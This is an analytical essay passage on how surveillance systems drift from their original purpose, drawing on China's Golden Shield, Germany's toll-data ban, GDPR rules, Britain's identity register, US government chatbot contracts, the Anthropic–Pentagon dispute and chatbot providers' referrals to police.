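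### Does having the tools lead to more repression?

Xu tested whether a better tool changes what officials do or whether only their intentions matter. The test case was Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that the central government began to fund in 2001. The first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in places such as hotels and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras. Golden Shield was built for policing, although it drew on everyday records such as ticket sales.

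Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that had it with changes in those still waiting. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12 percent more in counties with a completed system, depending on the method. For the second phase, Xu used a database of political prisoners. The average county detained 0.13 a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the figure. Welfare spending also grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. Xu attributes this to officials having less need to win over the rest of the population with welfare once they can identify their most determined opponents.

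This study is the best quantitative support for the cost-lowering account because the central government paid for most of Golden Shield. That covered F for the counties, and repression rose. The counties had similar institutions, and their leaders had similar career reasons to prevent protest, so differences in intention are a less likely explanation. They remain possible because the ministry did not choose the counties at random, though Xu found no link between past political arrests and selection for the cameras. The prisoner database also misses many people. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology only saves money for governments that would have been just as repressive without it.

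The evidence from Golden Shield does not show that a fare system would have the same effect. Golden Shield came with police to use it, training for them and a list of people to watch. Anyone using a fare system for policing would have to add all three.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, also found a difference between having cameras and being able to identify people. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect across a city. In the most heavily watched spots, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away.

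Street images seldom show who owns a camera, so this count probably mixes police cameras with those of shops and offices. The face-recognition measure comes from procurement records instead, but the paper does not isolate systems that changed purpose. The city-level result is also an association, and a city that buys face recognition may be tightening control in other ways. Still, the result fits *AI-tocracy* and is relevant to Volokh's street-camera vote. Adding face recognition to existing cameras may be the step that changes what the authorities can do about protest, even though installing the cameras is the larger construction project.

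Cameras can also reduce crime, as their supporters want. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more steeply in Chinese cities with denser surveillance networks between 2014 and 2019. To test whether the cameras caused the difference, they used the fact that cities near camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. These cameras were meant for mass surveillance from the start, so the result is not evidence about repurposing. It does suggest that local supply, and not only political will, affects how much surveillance a city gets.

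Other research covers how people respond to government surveillance but doesn't separate police tools from repurposed ones. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) found in an experiment with Chinese college students that digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than surveillance by human agents did. If so, it is also less politically damaging. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, P. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that digital surveillance also makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

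More surveillance does not necessarily reduce dissent. In Nandong's theoretical model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can frighten citizens into silence, but it can also give them an occasion to coordinate when they have access to public information. In Zhengzhou, the red codes did not end the protests.

### A study that would settle more

The ideal study would begin before anyone knew the outcome. To measure how often these systems are put to coercive use, researchers could take every contract for, say, plate readers or fare gates that cities signed in a given year and follow them for ten years. They would decide in advance what counted as coercive and include the systems that were never used that way.

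Finding out whether access to an installed system causes the coercion requires comparing places with similar systems and different access rules. Existing evidence rarely includes such a comparison. EFF, for example, attributes the wide range of police searches of Flock's network to the lack of a warrant requirement. This explanation is plausible, but logs from agencies that all search without warrants can't show what a warrant requirement would have changed.

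Suppose 200 similar towns install the same plate readers. Police can search the data freely in 100 of them and need a warrant in the other 100. After five years, police have used the readers to track protesters in 40 of the open-access towns and 10 of the warrant towns. Researchers would then check whether police in the warrant towns had tracked protesters some other way. If 30 more of those departments had done so with cameras they bought themselves, the total would be 40 in both groups, and the rival explanation, that police would have tracked protesters anyway, would be right. If none had, easy access to an installed system would account for the tracking in 30 of the 40 open-access towns.

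Researchers could better test the effect of the rules by studying a state law or court ruling that applies to every town in a state, especially if they could compare towns on either side of the state border. If towns chose their own rules, the results could be skewed, because voters who demand warrants may also elect police chiefs who are less interested in protesters. Researchers would also need arrest and court records, because the reasons given in search logs are unreliable.

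Researchers could do part of this now with driving licences. At least six states, including Utah, Vermont and Washington, have barred their licensing agencies from running face-recognition searches for civil immigration enforcement. Researchers could compare immigration arrests in those states before and after the ban with arrests in states that still allow the searches, and check whether ICE switched to commercial databases or other photographs. A smaller version of the same test is possible in San Diego, where police lost their plate readers in November 2026. Whether they now find the money for a replacement will give some idea of how much they valued the searches.

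## What has kept systems to their first purpose?

Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways since January 2005. A satellite receiver in the cab works out which toll roads a lorry has used, and cameras on gantries check that it has paid. The operator, Toll Collect, therefore holds records of routes, times and number plates. These would help detectives at least as much as London's charging records do, but German police may not use them, even to solve a murder.

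### How the German ban got its wording

The 2001 bill for Germany's toll law limited the use of toll data to collecting tolls and checking payment. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes a case about a stolen container lorry fitted with a Toll Collect device. In August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the seizure of the toll system's data, reading the limit narrowly in light of the rules on phone records.

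Parliament closed the gap in 2004, on the advice of the federal data protection commissioner, by adding a sentence that made it unlawful to pass on, use or seize toll data under any other law. The research service concluded that this sentence overrode both Germany's general data protection act, which let public bodies reuse personal data to prosecute crimes, and the code of criminal procedure, which gave investigators broad powers to collect evidence.

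The rules are now in the Federal Trunk Road Toll Act, in force since July 2011. The latest amendment, the *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. It lets toll inspectors read more data from the devices in lorries but does not give the police access to any of it. Toll Collect's *Data protection* states that investigators have no access "regardless of what the investigative purpose may be".

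The system has acquired some new uses. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021), a government bill, sought to clarify that officials could use toll data for statistics and as evidence when recovering unpaid tolls or fining people who evade them. A 2023 bill in the Bundestag provided for the use of pseudonymised toll data, in which codes replace identifying details. Both extensions are modest, and neither lets detectives look up a lorry.

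Politicians have often tried to open the toll data to other uses. Korte, Behrens and colleagues (2014) trace such demands back to 2002 in *Scanning von Kfz-Kennzeichen*, a set of questions to the government from the Left party. They complain that supporters tended to raise the idea after a crime that had shocked the public. According to Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, one call followed the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl in Kassel. But in 2008 Kay Nehm, a former federal prosecutor general, wanted to use the toll system against traffic offenders.

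A federal interior minister announced that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the ban on other uses of toll data. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, replied in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had agreed to the toll system only on condition that the data be used for nothing else. That condition probably helped the ban last, because anyone who wanted to repeal it had to break a known agreement in a public vote.

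The strongest argument against the ban is that the state has a duty to prosecute serious crime. In 2005 prosecutors investigating a driver who had used his lorry to kill someone could not consult the toll records. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages thought the ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a killing, but found too little evidence that this was such a case. It suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law into line with general data protection law, whose exception for crime would then have applied, but parliament has not done so.

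### The motorway shooter

The ban's best-known test began in July 2008, when somebody started shooting at vehicles on German motorways, mostly lorries carrying new cars. In 2009 a bullet seriously injured a woman driving near Würzburg. By September 2012 the police had counted 700 attacks, and the gunman had moved to more powerful ammunition. The police needed to know which vehicles had repeatedly been near the shootings. Toll records could have helped, especially as the gunman turned out to be a lorry driver.

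The police rented their own number-plate readers instead. The Bundestag's *Kennzeichenerfassung und Funkzellenabfrage im sogenannten Autotransporter-Fall* (2013), a government answer to members of parliament, describes the operation. The readers ran from 3 December 2012 at seven places on the motorways where most of the shootings had happened. They deleted their records every ten days, and officers saved the data for a particular period only when someone reported a suspected shooting.

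Officers saved 3,810,438 plates, recorded on 14 days between February and May 2013, and looked up the owners of 50 of them. They also used 593,075 phone records. On 23 June 2013 they arrested a 57-year-old man, apparently motivated by anger at other drivers, according to DW's *Autobahn shooter had road rage* (2013).

Renting the readers cost €33,915 a month, or roughly €230,000 for the whole operation, which is not much for an investigation that employed 90 officers. The delay may have mattered more. Jörg Ziercke, who led the federal criminal police, argued in 2014 that toll data would identify some offenders faster, and asked for access only in exceptional cases of the most serious crime. Korte and colleagues reply that the shooter case does not prove his point, because the police also relied on phone data and years of conventional detective work.

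Ziercke is probably right that the toll records would have helped, since very few lorries could have been near dozens of the shootings. But the ban explains only part of the delay, because the toll law did not stop the police from renting readers in 2009, and they did not do so until the end of 2012.

The ban made the police pay the building cost (F in the earlier cost rule) themselves. They were willing to pay it to catch a man who might kill someone, but would hardly have done so to catch the traffic offenders who interested Nehm. Their search was also narrower than a search of toll data would have been, because it covered seven places for less than seven months and ended with the arrest. Even so, a state data protection commissioner reportedly said that it lacked a sufficient legal basis, although the government maintained that he had reviewed the plan beforehand and nobody had objected.

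### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

Most systems in Europe have weaker protection than the German toll. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards apply.

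Suppose a bus company holds records of every journey made with its cards. It can use them to plan timetables, which is close to the original purpose and does passengers no harm. It would struggle to justify selling them to an insurer. Giving the police the names of everyone who travelled to a demonstration would also be incompatible with the original purpose. However, the GDPR allows an incompatible use if a national law provides for it and the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect public security or to prevent and prosecute crime. Once the police have the data, a separate EU directive governs how they use it, and national security lies outside the GDPR.

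Purpose limitation therefore restrains a company much more than it restrains a government that can pass laws. German constitutional law also limits the reuse of data from especially intrusive investigations. A Bundestag paper explains that the authority that collected the data may reuse them for the same task, to protect the same interests and to pursue the same offences, but must meet further conditions to use them for other purposes. The toll law is unusual because it removes powers that the police would otherwise have under other laws.

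Britain has moved the other way since leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists new uses that generally count as compatible with whatever purpose the data was first collected for. The list includes detecting and preventing crime, if the use is necessary. Ministers can add to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval but without a new Act.

A privacy notice gives people less protection than any of these laws. It describes what an organisation currently does with their data, and the organisation can rewrite it. The GDPR requires the organisation to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose, but being informed does not give them a veto. A minister's promise is no better if the law allows other uses, as it did in Singapore before the country limited police access to seven kinds of offence.

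Germany also planned a toll for cars, and in 2014 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, promised that other authorities, including the federal criminal police, would get the toll data "under no circumstances". His draft law let the operator keep records of drivers' movements for up to 13 months. Korte and colleagues asked which clause of the draft ruled out passing the data on. The promise was never tested, because in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the charge discriminated against foreign drivers, and Germany abandoned it before collecting any money.

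Even a limit written into a statute can weaken, as Sweden's did. In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency search internet traffic crossing the border. After a public outcry, the government kept the police and the security service from directing these searches. Naarttijärvi describes on Verfassungsblog how this separation eroded. In 2013 both gained the power to direct searches, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government later found this condition impractical, since the agency would have to stop reporting on a terrorist plot as soon as the police opened a case. In 2019 Sweden replaced the condition with a ban on using the intelligence in criminal investigations.

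There were reasonable arguments for each Swedish change and for Ziercke's request. The German ban may have been easier to defend because it has no exceptions. Once the police can use toll data to investigate murder, there is no obvious reason to refuse it for rape or kidnapping.

### Records that nobody holds centrally

In May 2020 Apple and Google released exposure notification, which let health authorities' apps warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19 without telling the authorities who had met whom. Police therefore had no central record of those meetings to search.

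Each phone created a new random key every day and used it to generate identifiers, which it broadcast by Bluetooth and changed every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the identifiers they received for 14 days. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the phone uploaded its recent daily keys to a server. Other phones downloaded the keys, regenerated the identifiers from them, and checked for matches among the identifiers they had stored. The server held the keys of infected users but no list of their contacts.

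Germany's official Covid app used this design and later added a check-in feature for venues, which kept the list of visits on each visitor's phone. The police in Mainz, who obtained a restaurant's guest list from Luca, could not have obtained one from the official app. They could still have seized a suspect's phone, but that would have meant investigating one person at a time.

The design also prevented health officials from using the apps to map how an outbreak had spread from person to person. The apps could still prevent infections. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales had averted several hundred thousand cases in its first three months.

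The companies also enforced the design against governments. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload the list of venues they had visited. This protected users, but it also let two American companies decide what an elected government could ask of people, and the companies could change their minds.

The barrier had other weaknesses. The same month, the privacy company AppCensus reported that Android phones were writing the identifiers to a system log that some pre-installed apps could read, a flaw Google had to fix. Governments could also avoid the design by building their own apps, as France did with a central server after Apple refused to relax its Bluetooth restrictions.

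### Deletion, expiry and incompatible equipment

An operator that has to collect data centrally can delete them quickly or remove the details that make them useful for tracking. Austria's toll law takes the second approach. As printed on the legal website JUSLINE, it allows some vehicle data to be stored to reduce future camera errors, but only in pseudonymised form and with no way to recover when or where a camera captured a vehicle. It forbids keeping images for this purpose. The data can be kept for more than three years, but a detective who obtained them would learn nothing about anyone's journey.

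Germany's toll gantries also photograph vehicles that owe no toll. Toll Collect's *Data protection & security* says that the system deletes those images within fractions of a second, without reading the plate. A later government could not search the deleted images, but it could order the operator to start keeping new ones, which would probably take a change of software rather than new gantries.

Deletion also fails to protect people if somebody else keeps a copy for longer, as London's police do with TfL's readings. An operator's deletion period therefore works only if it also binds everyone who receives the data.

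Laws can expire too, but legislators can renew them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 surveillance powers due to lapse at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Legislators must debate a power again when it is due to expire, but by then agencies rely on it and can argue that losing it would be dangerous.

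Incompatible equipment is a less reliable safeguard than any of these rules. London's three-year gap in police access was an accident, and engineers bridged it temporarily when the authorities wanted them to. To create such a barrier deliberately, a city would have to require it in every contract for new cameras.

### Britain's identity register

Britain destroyed its national identity database. The Labour government's Identity Cards Act 2006 created the National Identity Register to hold people's names, addresses, fingerprints and photographs. The first British citizens could buy a card for £30 in 2009, and about 15,000 people did. In May 2010 the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to scrap the scheme, formed a coalition government. Parliament cancelled the cards that December and gave the government two months to destroy the register. In February 2011 contractors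 shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes.

The scheme was easy to scrap partly because few people had joined it. No bank or hospital depended on the card, so few people supported keeping the register. The destruction was also incomplete, since foreign residents from outside Europe still had to hold biometric permits under a separate scheme.

The barrier lasted about 15 years, until the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, proposed a national digital identity in September 2025. People would hold it on their phones and would need it to prove their right to work. Its declared purpose was to prevent illegal employment, but the government also expected it to simplify applications for childcare, welfare and driving licences. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. In January 2026 the government dropped the plan to make the identity compulsory for workers, who would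 be able to prove their status digitally in other ways, such as with a biometric passport.

Destroying the old register did not prevent the new proposal, but it meant the government had to enrol people again and argue for the scheme in public. In November 2025 Britain's budget watchdog put the cost at £1.8 billion over three years. If the register had survived and grown, ministers might have needed only to add a phone app.

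However, they could build on the online accounts people already had for government services, and on the passport, visa and driving-licence records the state still held. Destroying the identity register had not removed the state's ability to identify people by their faces, because the passport office had most of their photographs too. In August 2025 the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported that police face-recognition searches of passport photographs had risen from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

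### Which barriers survive a change of government?

The barriers differ in how much work a new government would have to do to remove them, and in whether it could then search records made before it took office.

| Barrier | What a government would do to remove it | Could it search older records? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass an amendment | Yes, everything the operator still holds |
| No central collection | Change the software, or make people use another system | No, except on phones it seizes |
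| Deletion | Order the operator to stop deleting | Only those not yet deleted |
| Incompatible equipment | Pay for a connection or replace the equipment | Yes, if the equipment kept them |
| Destruction | Build a new system and enrol people again | No, unless copies survive |

Germany's ban on police use of toll data has lasted under four chancellors and several coalitions, including some whose interior ministers wanted to change it. This is good evidence that an ordinary statute can survive normal changes of government. But all of these governments accepted that they needed parliament's consent and had to obey the courts. A government with a loyal majority could repeal the ban in one vote. The police could then search records of past journeys as well as new ones, since toll records can be kept for years. In 2005 the law allowed some to be kept for three to six years.

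A government that takes power by force can change a system's purpose without a vote. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of biometric systems that foreign donors had helped to build, including one for paying soldiers and police. The payroll system was meant to stop commanders from claiming wages for people who did not exist. Its records could now help the Taliban find people who had fought against them, and the old government's privacy rules could not prevent that.

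A statute protects data only while each new government keeps the law and obeys it. Deleting or destroying the data requires a government's cooperation only until the data are gone. A later government can start collecting again, but it cannot recover the erased records unless somebody kept a copy. The German toll would be better protected if the operator also deleted each journey once the haulier had paid and the time for disputing the bill had passed. Repealing the statute would then expose a few months of journeys rather than several years.

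## Is general-purpose AI following the same path?

German law can limit the toll system to collecting tolls because the system does one job, and it is easy to tell when a detective's request falls outside it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does many jobs. The same model can translate a letter, tidy a spreadsheet or search thousands of people's social media posts for critics of a minister, depending on the instruction the user types.

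Function creep is hard to identify in a general-purpose AI system. Koops compares what a system does with its proper activity, but a general model's proper activity is more or less whatever its owner lets people use it for. Regulators have the same problem because much AI law, including the EU's AI Act, classifies systems by their intended purpose.

A chatbot also lacks some of the parts that make a charging camera or a workplace gate useful for control. It has user accounts and a log, but no camera on the street and no way to keep anyone out of a building. To find people, it needs data that somebody else collected, and to affect them, it needs an official or another program to act on its answers. Many government agencies already have both. For them, the adaptation cost, r in the earlier cost rule, is mostly the work of connecting the model to their files. The vendor may add obstacles, such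 as terms that ban certain uses and training that makes the model refuse some requests.

### The price of reading

Long before chatbots existed, governments could collect more data than they could review. People still had to watch the video, read the messages and match the names, and in Xinjiang this kind of work left officials with tired, red eyes. Sania and colleagues argue that AI sharply reduces the money and labour surveillance requires, but does not create authoritarian practices by itself.

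Suppose an agency wants to read the public posts of 10,000 people, at 7,500 words each. An agent reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour per person, or 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, the figure Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, that would cost $250,000. Vendors charge for language models by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of a word, so the same job would take 100 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, it would cost $300. That makes the model more than 800 times cheaper than the agent, while Bankston and Soltani thought courts should start to worry when surveillance became ten times cheaper.

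The model will also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 people are planning violence, and that the model flags nine of them along with 1 percent of everybody else. The agency gets about 109 names, of which 100 are innocent. Officers could read all 109 files in about 55 hours, for less than $3,000, so the agency could check every name and still save nearly all the money. But it could also carelessly skip the check and send officers to 109 addresses. AI has made finding people cheaper, but those visits and any arrests would cost as much as before.

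The Chinese police forces studied in *AI-tocracy* had to buy face recognition before they could use it. An agency whose staff already have a general-purpose model can try this kind of reading without buying anything new.

### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US federal government, began offering agencies the leading chatbots almost free. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency on 6 August. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price on 12 August, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents on 21 August, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). GSA announced that Claude would help federal workers "modernize operations" and "improve decision-making". Anthropic promised technical support to help agencies fit it into their work.

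These deals deploy AI for convenience on a very large scale. By OpenAI's count, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026. The agencies' building cost, F, was close to zero. But the vendor usually runs the model, can change it, and can set conditions on its use, so an agency doesn't own a chatbot the way London owns its charging cameras.

On 6 March 2026 GSA published a draft contract clause that would have removed many of those conditions. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under it, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own policies. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would override a vendor's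 terms of service wherever the two conflicted.

Under the draft, vendors would probably have had to drop their bans on particular uses and switch off any filters that enforced those bans. They would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. The draft did not explain how anyone would tell a filter's refusal from a trained one.

Another provision, meant to protect confidential data, would have made misuse harder to notice. It would have let a vendor's staff look at the government's prompts and the model's answers only when strictly necessary to run the system or deal with an incident. That limit is sensible for tax files, but a vendor that bans surveillance needs some way to find out whether a customer is doing it, and the draft left most of that checking to the government. It did require vendors to supply tools for keeping detailed records, which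 an internal inspector could have examined.

Those records would also have covered the government's own staff. The draft made every prompt the government's property and required vendors to make chat histories exportable. An agency could use those histories to investigate an employee who sold secrets, or to find out who had asked a chatbot for help with a complaint about the agency's director. The capability is installed, but the draft is not evidence that anyone has used it that way.

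### The government backs down

After contractors objected, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the "specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

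This was a real limit, but its strength depends on how the agency describes the work. An order for help with a benefits website would not cover reading protesters' posts, but one for "document analysis in support of the agency's mission" might. Venable advised AI providers to watch the breadth of each contract if they had concerns about how customers would use their systems.

The suppliers seem to have been worried mainly about their businesses. Besides the licence, they had complained about a ban on foreign components and the clause's very broad scope. After the June revision, they kept complaining about other things. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found more than 75 comments, many about who would be responsible for open-source models. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The political cost of the broad licence, P in the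 cost rule, therefore came largely from companies that wanted to keep selling to the government on their usual terms, and little of it came from the people whose files an agency might have searched.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a departure from its normal rules, which let the clause take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The changes since June listed in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) do not include the return of the broad licence. The clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

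The final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what this meant and that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political pressure than the drafts, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Officials who did so would be controlling what a chatbot tells its users, which is a different danger from using it to search for people.

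Meanwhile the cheap deals were running out. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal ended on 30 September and that its replacement gives agencies half-price usage until the end of 2028. The new deal is also open to state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI said it could reach about 23 million people. Anthropic followed in October with a 40 percent discount. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) says agencies had been dealing with their dependence on promotional prices. Google kept its 47-cent offer and in November extended it for a second time, until 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

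Charging for usage puts a small price on each extra page a model reads. The search of 10,000 people in the example would cost $300, or $150 with OpenAI's discount.

Agencies are also less tied to a particular chatbot than London's police are to the city's cameras. Several companies sell close substitutes, and the March draft required data formats that would make it easier to switch. Agencies may come to depend on language models, but they can choose the vendor. A vendor that refuses to allow a use therefore has limited power to prevent it.

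### Rights claimed and uses documented

The March draft never took effect in that form. It is good evidence of what officials wanted to be allowed to do, but it is not evidence of what they did.

The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists a Palantir service that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement process tips from the public. The service uses commercially available language models to summarise and translate the tips and to help investigators spot the urgent ones. The department had not trained the models further on its own data, so the agency was using general-purpose models for part of its enforcement work with little more than instructions and access to the tips.

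The tip service was meant for enforcement from the start, so it is not a case of a federal office chatbot being repurposed. It may get a faster response for someone reporting a kidnapping in Spanish, but it also speeds up the handling of a malicious tip about a neighbour.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The plan resembles the 10,000-person example and carries a severe penalty. Axios did not establish that the department was using one of the chatbots later sold for a dollar.

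OpenAI documented a different kind of use in an October 2025 report on misuse of its models. It had banned accounts that seemed to belong to people linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. Millions of people use ChatGPT for similar office work, but this user was planning surveillance. The request does not show that anyone built the system.

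In these cases, officials are using general models, or planning to use AI, for policing and control, but the cases don't show that the dollar deals led to this. To test that, a researcher would need agencies' usage logs and would have to look for searches about people that began only after staff were given a chatbot for other work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was using Claude before its dispute with Anthropic over how the model could be used. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

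Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account of the events. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

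GSA published its draft clause the same day, 6 March. The two demands were so similar that they probably reflected the same policy, although GSA's would have applied to civilian contracts.

The order of events resembles that of the earlier cases. The Pentagon took Claude with restrictions and asked to have them removed once the model was in its systems. But in the earlier cases, the owner of a system usually went along with the second use or had no way to object. Here the seller objected before anyone had shown that the Pentagon had used Claude for either prohibited purpose, and the government tried to penalize the company for objecting.

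Hegseth's department had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other, a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

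The two rulings concern separate designations, so neither cancels the other, but they are hard to reconcile. The California court thought the government was punishing a company for what it had said, while the majority in Washington treated a closely related decision as a reasonable judgment about security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings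 favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court reverses it.

Claude remained available elsewhere in the government despite the designation. GSA agreed on a 40 percent discount with Anthropic a month after the Pentagon won in court.

### Should the vendor or the government set the limits?

The government's side has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the Pentagon, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes aircraft doesn't get to choose which missions they fly. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as already illegal. Eastman (2026) defends the ruling on practical grounds in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, arguing that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions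 could interfere with essential operations.

Amodei replied in February that current law permits more than people realise. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, for a whole population. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a product is likely to fail.

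Amodei's argument about surveillance is better than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Many laws were written when the practical protections Justice Alito described still held, because no agency could read everything it was allowed to buy. "Any lawful use" is a much weaker limit once AI can read all of it with little effort. A vendor that refuses those terms restores a little of the practical protection that its own product removed.

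A vendor's ban is a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms once, and a company can relax them again without asking the public. Competitors can also take the business. Within about a day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed use for all lawful purposes, although OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label a supplier a security risk. That label can also make the Pentagon's other contractors remove the supplier's products. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, the public will hear about fewer disputes, and Congress will have less reason to decide which AI uses should be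 lawful.

### Chat records and the police

Chat logs fit the earlier pattern more closely than the federal contracts do. Providers store conversations to let users return to them and to improve the service. Users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, so the logs can be far more revealing than a list of journeys. Police can request these logs, and sometimes the provider contacts the police first.

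In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed how this works, in a post mainly about helping users in emotional distress. Software looks for users who seem to be planning to hurt other people and sends their conversations to human reviewers. The reviewers can ban an account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

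A mass shooting in Canada soon led OpenAI to loosen that threshold. In June 2025 the company had banned the account of a user who described violent scenarios. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's new criteria no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time, and the company said that under them it would have referred the account to the police.

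It's hard to object to that change after eight people have died. Thresholds usually fall after events like this, and calls to open Germany's toll data also tended to follow shocking crimes. The people reported by mistake under a looser rule are less visible. If a service has 800 million weekly users and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them each week, its reviewers will have to assess 8,000 innocent people a week, including some novelists. Even if the reviewers clear 99 percent, they will report about 80 to the police.

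OpenAI's referrals to police mean that moderation, which used to end with a closed account, can now lead to a police visit. The company automatically scans everyone's conversations to find the few that matter, which is closer to Sfera's scanning of every passer-by than to a detective's request for one person's file.

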